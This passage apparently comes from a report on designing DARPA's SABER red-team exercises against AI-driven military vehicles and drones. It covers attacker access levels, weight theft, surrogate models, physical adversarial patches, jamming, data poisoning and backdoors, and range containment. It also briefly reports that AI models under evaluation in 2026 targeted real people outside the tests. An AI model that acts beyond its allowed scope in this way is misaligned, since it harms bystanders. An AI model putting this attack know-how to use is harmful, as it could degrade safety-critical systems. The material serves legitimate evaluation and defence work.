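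An enemy who captures a drone may get either white-box or black-box access to its model. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (2022) points out that installing a model on users' devices gives any malicious user white-box access. By the same reasoning, an enemy who recovers a crashed drone may be able to read the model off its computer. But the owner may have locked the weights in an encrypted part of the chip. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (2023) uses this kind of protection as its example of unlimited black-box access, since the attacker can query the model indefinitely without seeing the weights.

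One kind of access can also make up for the lack of another. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) treats query access and knowledge of the training data separately. An attacker who has only a small part of the data can generate more examples and query the target model for their labels.

The table below illustrates what each level might include in a SABER-style exercise. It is not DARPA's scheme, and the grey-box column is one of many possible combinations.

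| What the team gets | White-box | Grey-box (one example) | Black-box | Hidden-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Full copy | None | None | None |
| Architecture | Full description | Family of model | None | None |
| Training data | All of it | A sample | None | None |
| Queries | Unlimited | Limited, with scores | Limited, labels only | None |
| Hardware | Sensors and computer to examine | Sensor models and settings | General list of sensors | General list of sensors |
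| Documentation | Design papers and test reports | Operator's manual | Public material | Public material |
| Blue team's pipeline | Diagrams and permission to read its files | Diagrams | None | None |
| Observation during a run | Video and the vehicle's own records | Video | View from beside the track | None until all designs are final |

Organisers may also need to record what the red team is told about defences, because a team that knows about a defence can look for ways around it from the start. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) tests a defence for image classifiers against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The best-informed attacker knows everything, including the defence's settings. Another knows the architecture and the defence but not the weights, and the least-informed knows only the architecture.

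A report that describes an exercise only as "grey-box" would omit most of these differences. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes questions to guide red-team exercises, including what access participants have to the model. For a vehicle, an adequate answer would need about as much detail as one column of the table.

### DARPA's two statements

Bastian's solicitation of 12 March 2025 rules out giving the red team any system access in advance, including copies of the weights. By 31 March, DARPA had told bidders that it would experiment with all four levels, from white-box to hidden-box. It also planned to vary access to the blue team's infrastructure, and to examine the effect of providing different amounts of information about the target.

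These statements are partly compatible, because the organisers can give a team information without giving it access. They can describe the vehicle's architecture to the attackers and still make them break into its computer themselves. But the weights are both information about the model and a file that someone would have to hand over. If the organisers never provide them, the red team can work under white-box conditions only by obtaining the weights itself, and DARPA can't plan an experiment that depends on the team succeeding.

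DARPA's plan can be read to mean that the organisers fix the red team's level of access before each experiment, just as they choose the terrain. This is the natural reading of its promise to provide different amounts of information, and an experiment on the effect of access needs somebody to control that access.

Alternatively, the red team might have to gain access during the event. This fits the solicitation and an FAQ answer that attackers must gain access "alongside the application of the AI attack effect". It also fits Bastian's complaint that earlier research ignored how an attacker would get the weights.

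DARPA could use both approaches at different stages. If AI testing follows the cybersecurity phases, as Bastian's slides propose, the blue team could give the red team access to its model in the cooperative phase, and the red team could work with less information in the adversarial phase. DARPA has not said it will do this. If it does, it will need different attackers for the adversarial phase.

Most likely, the organisers decide what the team knows at the start, and the team is free to find out more. This fits nearly everything DARPA has said, except that a white-box start would still require DARPA to relax its rule about the weights.

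### When the red team obtains the weights

This arrangement becomes complicated if the red team finds out more than it was told. Suppose the team starts with black-box access on Monday and breaks into the blue team's model store on Wednesday. It copies the weights and uses them to design a board that halves the vehicle's speed on Friday.

If access is supposed to stay fixed, Friday's runs no longer belong to the black-box condition. The organisers could forbid the team to use the weights, but SABER's scope rule explicitly allows the team to use them. Relabelling the runs as white-box would describe what the team knew on Friday, but would hide that it started without the weights and needed several days to get them.

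If the exercise treats access as something to be won, the red team has succeeded. It has carried out a complete AI kill chain, from the break-in to slowing the vehicle. But the result provides little evidence of how much the weights contributed, since the team might have found an equally good design in the same week without them.

The organisers can answer both questions if they record each team's starting level and the time of each change. They should first compare teams by starting level, much as medical researchers compare patients by the treatment they were assigned, even if some didn't keep to it. This shows what an enemy who starts with a given amount of information can achieve. A comparison by the level teams eventually reached is harder to interpret, because the teams that steal the weights are probably more skilful.

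A team can also change levels without a break-in. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* notes that an attacker who copies a model through black-box queries can then work in a white-box setting. An organiser who wants to keep a team at black-box level therefore has to limit its queries as well as guard the weights.

Access also affects the red-team effectiveness score, because the time and cost of stealing the weights should presumably count as part of the attack. In the earlier worked example, the baseline attack scored 1.48, with normalised time and cost of 0.6 and 0.5. If obtaining the weights accounted for half of each, a team that was given the weights would score 1.86 for the same damage. That is 26% higher, which would beat DARPA's sixth-month target of 20% without any improvement in the team's tools. A fair comparison with the baseline would have to use the same starting level of access.

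Attackers in a later experiment may start with model weights stolen in an earlier one, unless the organisers stop red-team members from sharing those weights with each other. Retraining the model between events would make the stolen copy less accurate, but it might still be useful for preparing attacks.

### The case for full access

Supporters of full access argue that secrecy may fail. An enemy can capture a drone, bribe an engineer or break into a supplier's network. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, advises researchers to assume that the adversary knows exactly how a defence works. If a vehicle is safe only while its model remains secret, its owner should know this before an enemy gets a copy.

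One reply is that secrets do not all leak at once, and that the owner can encrypt the weights and retrain the model after a loss. Even the 2019 guide accepts that an owner may keep a limited amount of information secret, provided that an attacker can't extract it with queries. This reply is reasonable for a model in a well-protected chip, but weaker for a model that several contractors have copied and that runs on hundreds of drones, any of which might land in enemy territory.

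The second premise is that a red team has far less time than a real enemy. A SABER experiment lasts about a week, while a hostile state could study the same type of vehicle for years. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024) urges red teams to simulate persistent, well-resourced and highly motivated adversaries. Giving the red team the weights would save it some of the work that such an enemy could do beforehand.

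But extra information is a poor substitute for extra time, because an enemy might study a vehicle for years without ever obtaining its weights. A team that has the weights may also concentrate on attacks that need them and neglect simpler ones. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images, without calculating gradients. A white-box team should therefore spend part of its week on crude methods too.

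The third premise is that a failed blind attack proves little. A team without the weights may fail because the model is robust, or because the team picked a poor stand-in for it. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a model that resists every white-box attack also resists every black-box attack, but the reverse doesn't follow. Researchers have learned this repeatedly. NIST notes that they have published defences tested against relatively weak adversaries, only for stronger attacks to break them.

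The logic holds for the full set of possible attacks, but a red team tries only a few of them. Some defences distort the gradient without making the model much more robust, so a white-box team that relies on the gradient may fail where a team that only queries the model succeeds. A failed white-box attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, but it is still better evidence than a failed blind attack, particularly if the team tried methods that don't use the gradient.

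The debate about commercial models has been similar. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was insufficient for audits. Ee and colleagues warned that the interfaces sold to ordinary customers may not give outside testers enough technical information. They recommended special research interfaces that would, for example, let testers train a model further or compare it with related models. But they recognised that deeper access makes it easier for the weights or other secrets to leak, and suggested tools that would let outsiders test a model without taking a copy.

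### The case for restricted access

The main argument for restricting access is that tests with full access overstate what a real adversary could do. DARPA points out that in most laboratory demonstrations, researchers had access to the AI's inner workings. Bastian treats the results of these demonstrations as an upper bound on what attacks can achieve. He adds that the results may make the Department of Defense less willing to adopt AI, which would be a mistake if the attacks don't work in the field.

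Some evidence suggests that real attackers manage without inside knowledge. NIST reports that ID.me, a company that verifies identities online, detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of other people, and none of these methods requires a copy of the face-recognition model.

A supporter of full access can reply that people committing benefit fraud are a poor guide to what a hostile army would do. An owner deciding whether to trust a weapon may also want to know the most a fully informed attacker could do, as long as nobody mistakes that for a forecast. This reply is persuasive when the owner is deciding whether to deploy the weapon at all, but less helpful when the owner has money to fix only one weakness and has to guess which one an enemy would find.

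The second argument is that gaining access is part of the attack. A team that receives the weights on the first morning doesn't test the passwords, encryption and staff that are supposed to protect them. It also doesn't show how long a theft would take or whether the blue team would notice. The solicitation presents extracting information as a possible result in itself, because the information could support a later attack.

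Ordinary cyber tests can check much of the protection around a model's weights. If SABER's red team spends the whole week trying to steal the weights and fails, the organisers won't learn how well the perception model withstands a white-box attack. They could set a deadline and hand over the weights if the team hasn't obtained them by then. They would learn something about both the protection and the model, but would have to report the two results separately.

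The difficulty of gaining access also affects which attacks make sense. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes cyber attacks on the AI part of a system as often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model, assuming the attacker already has cyber access. Someone who can copy the weights from a vehicle's computer may also be able to alter them, and then has little need to fool the model with a painted board. White-box evasion is more useful to an enemy who can read a model but not change it. An enemy who captured one drone would be in this position with the rest of the fleet, which may run the same model.

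### How much secrecy is worth

Much of the disagreement depends on how likely the enemy is to have the weights. The invented figures below show each vehicle's speed under attack as a fraction of its normal speed.

| | White-box attack | Hidden-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Vehicle B | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Vehicle B would look better in a white-box test alone, and vehicle A in a hidden-box test alone. If q is the probability that the enemy has the weights, A's expected speed is 0.95 − 0.45q and B's is 0.75 − 0.05q. The two are equal when q is 0.5, so A is the better choice only if the owner thinks the enemy probably doesn't have the weights.

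A and B also need different repairs. A's owner should put more effort into protecting the weights, while B's owner would gain little from better secrecy and should work on the model itself. Neither owner could have learned this from tests at a single level, which is a good reason for DARPA to try several.

This will be difficult to do well. Even two settings for each of the eight rows in the earlier table would give 256 combinations, and SABER has only eight experiments. The organisers would do better to change one or two things at a time, starting with access to the weights and the ability to query the model. If the same people take part throughout, the restricted conditions have to come first. Participants would then have had more practice by the time they got more access, so some of their advantage would come from experience instead of access.

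No published experiment seems to have compared all four levels on the same vehicle or drone. Li and Guo's result shows that an attacker with very little information can do serious damage, at least to a photo-recognition service, but not how much more damage the attacker could have done with the weights. DARPA could measure that difference, because it can ask the blue team for the weights.

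## Simulators and surrogate systems

SABER's attackers have access to the real vehicle or drone for only about four weeks in each nine-month exercise, so they need a substitute to practise on between events. The substitute never matches the real system exactly, so some attacks that work in rehearsal will fail at the event, and the team may discard others that would have worked.

### Four kinds of stand-in

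The blue team's own simulator draws a landscape, works out what the sensors would record there, and feeds the result to the vehicle's software. The red team can use it to see the consequences of a mistake as well as the mistake itself, such as whether mislabelling a rock makes the vehicle slow down. However, the blue team probably built the simulator to improve the driving, and may have had no reason to include glare on a printed board or a jammed satellite receiver.

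A duplicate is a copy of the real system, with the same sensors and software. It is the most faithful stand-in and usually the most expensive. If SABER's ground vehicle comes from RACER, which nobody has confirmed, a duplicate should be relatively easy to make. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes software that users can install on any ground vehicle with suitable sensors. The article also reports that retraining a model for new terrain now takes a day instead of weeks. A duplicate could therefore be out of date by the next event unless the blue team keeps sending new versions.

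A surrogate built from similar parts might consist of an ordinary off-road buggy with a comparable camera and a public perception model that the red team has trained on pictures of similar terrain. The team can take it apart and attack it as often as it likes, but the surrogate may not make the same mistakes as the real vehicle.

A written specification lists details such as the sensors, their resolution and their height. A red team can't run an attack on it, but can use it to decide what kind of surrogate to build and to rule out some attack designs in advance. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, studied printed patterns on vehicle roofs as seen from a drone. In one setting, each camera pixel covered 5.6 cm of ground, while the pattern had 256 points across two metres. About seven points therefore fell across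 each pixel, and the camera would average them into a single colour. A red team could calculate this from a specification before printing anything.

### What DARPA offered

DARPA planned to start giving contractors the promised general information at the programme's launch, and to add more as it planned the exercises. It said the government team "may provide a surrogate system", but that contractors should be ready to use their own. When a bidder asked for sample systems or sensors to study the chips and communication paths, DARPA replied that the government team would provide some things and that it "wouldn't hurt" to budget for equipment.

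Another bidder asked whether the red team would have access to the blue team's hardware, simulations or specifications. DARPA answered only that it would vary access to the blue team's infrastructure. That could include a shared simulator, but DARPA didn't promise one, and it didn't offer a duplicate in any of its answers.

A prudent contractor would therefore have planned to receive a short specification and build its own surrogate. It knew the likely sensors and that the models would be small, and DARPA told bidders to assume that the drone carries a graphics processor. Bastian's slides illustrate the drone exercise with pictures from the website of Skydio, a drone manufacturer, which may hint at the drone's make or may be only illustrations. The solicitation also lists experience in moving from simulation to reality as a possible strength for the company that integrates the toolkit, so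 DARPA evidently expected this step to be difficult.

### From one model to another

An attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was prepared on. Attacks can transfer because models that learn the same task from similar images often rely on similar features. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) names training data, architecture and complexity as the main factors that make a surrogate resemble its target. It also found that some laboratory rules for choosing a surrogate do not hold in real settings. For instance, laboratory experiments had favoured simple surrogates, but in real settings a surrogate of suitable depth could do better than both simpler and deeper ones.

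The most relevant field test for a driverless vehicle used ordinary cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a road sign from a camera. They prepared each attack on two public surrogate models, then drove four recent commercial cars past the altered signs. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits (one does both), so the team had 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign, and tried each three times.

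The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two each succeeded three times out of three, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests.

The earlier transfer figures were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The attack with the best published rate, 89.8%, failed against every car, while one with a published rate of 18.9% was among the two that succeeded. Each of these two worked only when Wang and colleagues prepared it on one of the two surrogates, and they needed different surrogates. A SABER contractor that practised on a single model could easily have discarded one of them. It would be safer to prepare attacks on several different models and bring more than one design to the range.

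With only three runs per combination, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. The low overall rate is much more reliable than the result for any one combination. The tests also took place at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in sunshine, conditions very different from cross-country driving.

One reason for the failures may be that a car's behavior depends on more than its camera model. Three of the four cars remembered a sign once they had detected it, even if it had been out of sight for a minute, and forgot it only after driving past. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign on only about 35% of approaches. When Wang and colleagues accounted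 for memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from a published range of roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

But memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car without it resisted every attack on its stop-sign recognition, while two attacks fooled a car that had it. Differences between the surrogates and the cars' own models probably also mattered.

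Bastian's slides list a three-dimensional map and a model of the surroundings among the ground vehicle's AI components. If these store earlier observations, a surrogate with only a camera and a perception model will make the vehicle look easier to fool than it is.

### From the screen to the field

An attacker with a perfect copy of the model still has to get the attack through the physical world and into the sensor. Bastian's solicitation lists the main difficulties for images. A board seen from 60 degrees off centre appears half as wide. Sunlight, weather and the camera's own processing all change its colours. Motion blurs fine detail, since a vehicle at 20 km/h travels almost 6 cm in a hundredth of a second.

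Printing alone can remove most of an attack's effect. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), a digital patch reduced object detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66, but the printed version reduced it only to 0.90. More than 99% of the pixels changed colour between the file and the print.

How well a simulator predicts such losses depends on how it represents the scene. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) photographed seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, from many directions and reconstructed each scene in three dimensions. They inserted a patch into the reconstruction, stuck a printed copy on the real object, and compared the two from matching camera positions. They also tried the common shortcut of bending a flat picture of the patch to suit the viewing angle and pasting it onto the image.

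| Viewing position | Success with the printed patch | Reconstruction's prediction | Pasted patch's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, nearly head-on | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m, more than 45° off centre | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| Over 3 m, nearly head-on | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| All positions | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

The reconstruction's overall prediction is within a percentage point of the truth, but partly because its errors cancel out. Beyond three metres it greatly overestimates the attack, and Yuan and Zhang relied on it only at shorter distances. A SABER vehicle will usually be much further than three metres from a board when it has to choose a route. The same method might work at longer range with better data, but these results don't show that it would.

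A simulator can also rank designs in the wrong order, so a team that takes only its best digital design to the range may leave a more effective one behind. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used full knowledge of the detector to compare a patch on a car's roof with strips laid around the car. In digital tests, the strips cut the detector's score for the presence of an object by 85.51%, against 72.59% for the roof patch. They then printed the patterns and filmed real cars from about 40 m up. In two sets of tests with parked cars in sunlight, the roof patch cut the average score by 75% and 72%, and the strips cut it by 57% and 25%.

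Woo and Lee also found that adding simulated rain, fog and snow while preparing the patches did not help and generally made them weaker, so a more elaborate simulation does not always produce a stronger attack. However, they did not test the printed patches in rain or fog, where the extra preparation might have helped.

Other attacks have worked well in the real world. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) describes an attack on software that recognises drones from their radio signals. When the researchers transmitted their prepared signal over the air, most of the models missed at least 99% of the target drone's signals. This may be partly because a transmitted signal avoids the effects of printing and sunlight, and SABER's electronic-warfare specialists may face a smaller gap between simulation and reality than its specialists who print patches. *Transferable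 Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also reports consistently high success rates for its printed patches in real scenes. But *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) warns that researchers usually assess patches in the real world only in a limited, qualitative way, so it is hard to say how common such successes are.

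The practical remedy is to check the simulator against a few real runs. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) used a limited set of physical vehicle tests to calibrate more than 10,000 simulated scenarios for a vehicle's perception system. SABER's baseline experiment could serve the same purpose. If the government team ran its existing attacks both on the range and in the simulator, the red team would know from the start where the simulator was wrong.

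### An attack that works only in the simulator

Suppose the red team designs a board that cuts the vehicle's average speed from 20 km/h to 12 km/h in the blue team's simulator. At the event, the vehicle passes the printed board six times without slowing down. There are at least four possible reasons:

- The simulator has a wrong model of the camera, perhaps one that ignores how the real camera adjusts to bright sun.
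- The vehicle runs a newer version of the software.
- The red team delivered the attack badly, with faded colours or the board at the wrong angle.
- The vehicle is robust, for example because its laser scanner overrules the camera.

Before looking for a cause, the assessors should check whether six failures are surprising given the success rate the simulator predicted. Six failures in a row would be almost impossible by chance if that rate were 80%, but would happen nearly half the time if it were 12%. Shrestha and colleagues had to consider this when they tested printed patterns on die-cast model vehicles. None of their 21 valid trials succeeded, but that result was still consistent with a true success rate of up to 13.3%, and their simulation had predicted 12.1%. They rightly declined to conclude that the attack doesn't transfer.

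If chance is an unlikely explanation, four further runs can distinguish between the possible causes. Most of these runs need only a computer and the data from the failed runs.

| Further run | If the attack works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Feed the simulator's pictures to the vehicle's current software | The software version is not to blame | The newer version resists the attack |
| Feed the vehicle's recorded pictures to the simulator's copy of the software | The real camera captured the attack well enough | The real pictures differ from the simulated ones, because of the camera model or the delivery |
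| Measure the board as it actually stood and rebuild it in the simulator | The camera model is probably wrong | Poor delivery explains the failure |
| Insert the false label directly into the vehicle's software and drive | The vehicle is vulnerable to the error, but the board didn't cause it | The rest of the vehicle copes with the error |

There may be more than one cause. If the attack fails in both of the first two runs, the software and the pictures have each changed enough to defeat it.

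The last run borrows an idea from *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), which measured how often real detectors recognised attacked stop signs, then made the simulated car miss signs at the same rate. This removed the need to trust the simulator's rendering of the sign. On SABER's range, inserting the error would show what the vehicle does with a wrong label, whether or not anyone can produce that label with paint.

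The assessors should also test a plain board of the same size as the patterned one, both in the simulator and on the range. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulated tests on object detectors, the presence of an object on the roof alone accounted for between half and nine tenths of the apparent success. If a plain board slows the simulated vehicle just as much, the red team's board is working only as an obstacle and its pattern has no effect.

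These runs require the vehicle's recordings and current software, which belong to the blue team. Since DARPA ruled out exchanges between the red and blue teams during tests, the government team would have to do the runs. They are worth doing because the four causes lead to different decisions. The red team can reprint a faded board overnight, and the blue team can correct a camera model before the next event. The vehicle's owner has reason to be reassured only if the vehicle or its new software resisted the attack.

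### The price of sharing a simulator

A red team with the blue team's simulator may learn the simulator's flaws instead of the vehicle's. The search itself makes this more likely, because the team looks for whatever design and position do the most damage, and a large error in the simulator can look like a large weakness in the vehicle. Yuan and Zhang, for example, divided the viewing positions into eight groups by distance and angle. With the pasted patch, the best group for the attacker was close up and far off centre. In reality that group was the worst of the eight, so a team that trusted the pasted patch would have put its board where it was useless.

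SABER's scoring penalizes such mistakes because the time and money spent on preparing an attack count against the red team. The opposite mistake is harder to notice, because a team that drops a design after a poor simulated result never finds out that it would have worked. The pasted patch, for example, underestimated the real attack beyond three metres. Teams can protect themselves by trying their designs on a second simulator or a surrogate with different flaws, and by testing a few poorly rated designs on the range.

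The other risk is that the simulator could leak. An enemy with a copy could rehearse attacks as the red team does, but with no deadline and nobody watching. The damage would be greatest if the simulator contained the vehicle's real perception model. Sharing that model would also change the exercise, since even a locked copy would let the red team query it without limit. Testing how well the blue team guards the model's weights would make little sense while several contractors held copies.

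The blue team could replace the real model with a similar one before sharing the simulator. A leak would then do less harm, but the red team would again depend on its attacks transferring to the real model. Contractors could instead use the full simulator remotely on a government computer, which would keep the files in one place and record every query. This protects the model better than handing out copies, though a contractor could still learn a lot about the model from its answers.

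For SABER, the best compromise may be to let contractors develop attacks on their own surrogates and have the government team try the most promising attacks in the full simulator, or on a duplicate, shortly before each event. Fewer people would handle the real model, and contractors would see too few results to tune their attacks to the simulator's flaws. But they would learn more slowly, which is a serious drawback when the next experiment is only two or three months away.

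## The shared site, its networks and its boundaries

When a SABER event begins, the contractors switch from their surrogates to the real vehicle or drone for about a week. The site has to provide a realistic target, record what happens, and keep the attacks from reaching anyone outside the exercise. Containment became an urgent problem in the summer of 2026, when AI models under evaluation targeted real people and organisations unconnected to the tests.

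### Ground, computers and instruments

The first exercise needs terrain of varying difficulty, and the second also needs airspace. The red team has to attend in person. When a bidder asked about using a crowd of remote testers, DARPA replied that the red-teaming would take place on site, "making distributed operations tough".

At each event, the government team provides computers and a platform for training, packaging and deploying models. Contractors should also be ready to bring their own equipment, which they need anyway for the months between events. DARPA advised bidders to include cyber and electronic-warfare hardware in their proposals, though the government might supply some. It also told the contractors who build individual attacks that it would help if they could deliver the effects themselves, although that isn't their job. A spare transmitter is useful because the next event is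 months away.

DARPA has published little about the instruments used in SABER, which measures the ground vehicle's average speed. If the red team feeds the vehicle's satellite receiver a false position, any speed calculated from that receiver will also be wrong. The assessors therefore need an independent measurement, for example from cameras at known positions beside the track.

Everyone's clocks also need to agree. At 20 km/h, the vehicle covers about 5.6 metres a second. If the red team's clock is two seconds off, the assessors will misplace the vehicle by about 11 metres at the moment a jammer came on, and they may conclude that the jammer caused a swerve that had already begun.

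### One range, separate networks

Everyone at an event shares the site, the weather and the timetable, but not a network. DARPA promised the red team, meaning the contractors and the government team, its own network at the classification level set by the programme's classification guide. The blue team must not use it, because a blue-team engineer who could read the red team's files would know which boards to expect and could prepare the vehicle for them.

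DARPA called the computing platform shared but did not name its users. Bastian's solicitation separately promises a working AI pipeline that can retrain models, as part of what the red team may attack. If the platform and the pipeline were the same installation, the red team would have accounts on the system it is supposed to break into, but the solicitation rules out giving the red team credentials. Most likely there are two installations, one for the red team to work on and one that belongs to the blue team and serves as the target.

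| Resource | Who uses it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Range, timetable and safety arrangements | Everyone | Inferred |
| Red-team network | Contractors and government team | DARPA's answers to bidders |
| Attack tools and designs | Contractors and government team | DARPA's answers to bidders |
| On-site computing platform | Probably the red team | DARPA calls it shared but does not name the users |
| Blue team's AI pipeline | Blue team, and the red team as far as it has or gains access | Solicitation and DARPA's answers |
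| Blue team's command nodes | Blue team; cyber attacks on them are out of scope | DARPA's answers to bidders |
| Measurements of each run | Government team, as assessor | Inferred |

Full sharing within the red team conflicts with DARPA's plan to vary how much attackers know. If one group has the model's weights and another must work without them, a single shared folder can spoil the comparison. The organisers could divide the network into compartments, one for each level of access, and open them after the event. Compartments would also limit the damage from a break-in, since the network holds every contractor's working attacks.

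If all digital attacks pass through one monitored connection between the red team's network and the target, the assessors can see what went through and when, and the controller can shut the connection. Attacks through the air or beside the track bypass it, so somebody has to watch for those separately.

### A pipeline that can retrain

DARPA would not guarantee that the blue team would retrain its model on poisoned data. For such an attack to work during an event, the bad examples have to get into the data store and survive any checks, the blue team has to retrain on them before the week is over, and the new model has to make the intended mistake. With invented chances of 60%, 30% and 70% for these steps, the attack succeeds with a probability of

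0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126

or about 13%. A failure would tell the assessors very little, because the likeliest reason is that nobody retrained the model.

With a second copy of the pipeline, the organisers could test separately whether the poison works and whether it would reach the model. On the copy, they would make sure that the poisoned data enters the training set and that the model is retrained on it. On the live pipeline, they would let the blue team work as usual and see whether the poisoned data is used in retraining. DARPA's promise to "test poisoned data pipelines" allows for this design, though DARPA has not described one.

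Retraining takes about a day in RACER's case. The assessors also need a model retrained on clean data for comparison, because retraining changes a model's behaviour even when nobody has tampered with the examples. One of each may not be enough, since two models trained on the same data will differ a little because of random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Training three poisoned models and three clean ones would take six days on a single machine, which is nearly the whole event, or one day on six machines. Otherwise, the red team could prepare the models beforehand on a surrogate pipeline, with the usual doubt about whether the results carry over.

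### Restoring the starting state

Anything one attack leaves behind may affect the result of the next, so the organisers need to return the system to a known state between trials.

Software is the easiest part of the site to restore between trials. The organisers save a complete copy of each computer before the event and load it again after each trial. To check that they have restored a file exactly, they can compare its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, with the original's. Changing even one of the model's weights will almost certainly change the hash.

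Checking that the vehicle drives normally again does not show that its model is clean, because a vehicle whose model has a backdoor also drives normally until it meets the trigger. A few hundred poisoned pictures left in the data store could also enter the model at the next retraining, perhaps months later in another experiment, so the organisers should also reload the whole store rather than try to pick out the bad pictures.

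Testers also need to clear the vehicle's memory. If the vehicle builds a map of its surroundings, the map may still contain a false obstacle from an earlier run, and the vehicle may steer around it after the red team has taken the board away. Testers have to remove the boards themselves and move the track when ruts get too deep. They can't reproduce the sunlight of an earlier run, so they should mix attacked and unattacked runs through the day instead of doing one kind in the morning and the other in the afternoon.

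All of this reduces the number of runs. Suppose the teams work ten hours a day for seven days and each run takes 20 minutes. With a ten-minute reset after each run, they can fit in 140 runs, but with a 40-minute reset they can fit in only 70. Halving the number of runs makes the statistical margin of error about 40% wider, so a faster reset is worth spending money on.

Some attacks only work if the system is not restored between steps. If a red team steals a password on Monday, poisons the data on Tuesday and plans to show the trigger on Friday, restoring the pipeline on Wednesday would undo the attack. For such attacks, the organisers should restore the system only before and after the whole sequence, and run unrelated trials on a different copy.

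### Temporary sites and standing ranges

Bastian found that AI red teams lacked a testing ground where they could combine cyber, physical and digital attacks. He included a picture credited to a page about Muscatatuck, an existing military training site in Indiana, so he may have been thinking more of the equipment and staff such an exercise needs than of land.

Standing ranges exist for purely digital exercises. The Pentagon's National Cyber Range Complex began as a DARPA project, and NATO uses a range in Estonia for exercises in which teams defend simulated networks. These ranges build networks largely out of virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Staff can keep one customer's event separate from another's, delete everything afterwards, and rebuild the same network from a stored design a year later. Deletion matters more at a standing range than at a temporary site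 because the next customer may be a competitor or may work at a different level of secrecy.

Software ranges also make exercises easy to repeat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, uses them to measure whether a model could carry out a cyber attack. AISI ran a challenge 122 times, with seven models and two ranges, in the evaluation covered by its *Incident Report* (2026). It credits the security company SpecterOps with designing and building some of its ranges. The company's marketing page, *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*, advertises ready-made scenarios that can run in several copies at once. Each scenario has at least one known route to the goal, so an attacker's failure can't be due to an impossible task, provided the organisers have set the range up correctly.

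A vehicle range can't run in several copies, but a permanent one would still help SABER a good deal. Its staff would know how the instruments behave and would have rehearsed an emergency stop. The ground would also stay roughly the same, so assessors could compare a vehicle tested this year with one tested three years later. At a temporary site, the organisers have to work out most of this in the first days of a week-long event. SABER plans to hold four experiments in each region, which would reduce the problem if they all used the same ground, but DARPA has not confirmed that they will.

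The main disadvantage of a permanent range is that teams become familiar with it. A blue team that has trained its model on pictures of the range will do better there than elsewhere, and a red team will learn which bend suits a decoy. An enemy can also exploit a familiar range. Bastian's solicitation gives the example of a poisoned model that performs well on test ranges but worse in one specific environment. If testers always use the same valley, such an attack will go unnoticed. Testers with a well-instrumented permanent range therefore still need occasional trials on unfamiliar ground that resembles the places where the owner will use the vehicle.

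### Rules of engagement and the power to stop

Rules of engagement set out what the red team may attack, by what means and when, and what everyone must do if something goes wrong. SABER's scope rules cover part of this, but they mainly determine which attacks count and do little to protect people nearby, such as a farmer with a tractor.

Radio attacks can reach past the site's fence. A jamming signal strong enough to affect a vehicle at the edge of the range will also reach receivers beyond it. The ground vehicle will probably rely partly on satellite positioning, as aircraft and ambulances do. To limit interference outside the site, the organisers can use a weak transmitter close to the vehicle, limit the hours of jamming, and coordinate with the civil authorities in advance. They can also feed the interference into the receiver by cable, which is safe but does not test whether the red team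 could get a transmitter close enough.

A vehicle with altered model weights might drive at a person, so an emergency stop must work without the model or any network that the red team may attack. A radio-controlled switch that cuts the engine would be enough for the ground vehicle.

The drone is harder to contain. Drones are commonly required to land or fly home when they lose their radio link, but SABER's drone is supposed to continue its mission after an enemy has cut the link. The usual rule would therefore end every run just as the test of that ability began. The organisers could reserve a separate link that the red team may not jam, or fit an independent device that brings the drone down if it leaves the permitted area. Either would make the exercise slightly less realistic, but that is reasonable to keep an armed or heavy drone away from a road.

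Someone also has to decide when to stop an exercise. A red-team member whose attack is about to succeed has a reason to let the vehicle go further, while a blue-team engineer has a reason to stop it early. Military exercises usually give this decision to a neutral controller, often called the white cell. Neither the solicitation nor DARPA's answers to bidders mentions one for SABER, where the assessors also carry out the attacks.

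Even justified early stops can distort the results. Suppose the blue team halts every run in which the vehicle heads for a ditch, and the assessors leave those runs out. The average speed will look better than it should because the worst runs are missing. The rules should specify in advance how to score a stopped run, and the controller should record who asked for the stop and why.

### Logs that neither side can alter

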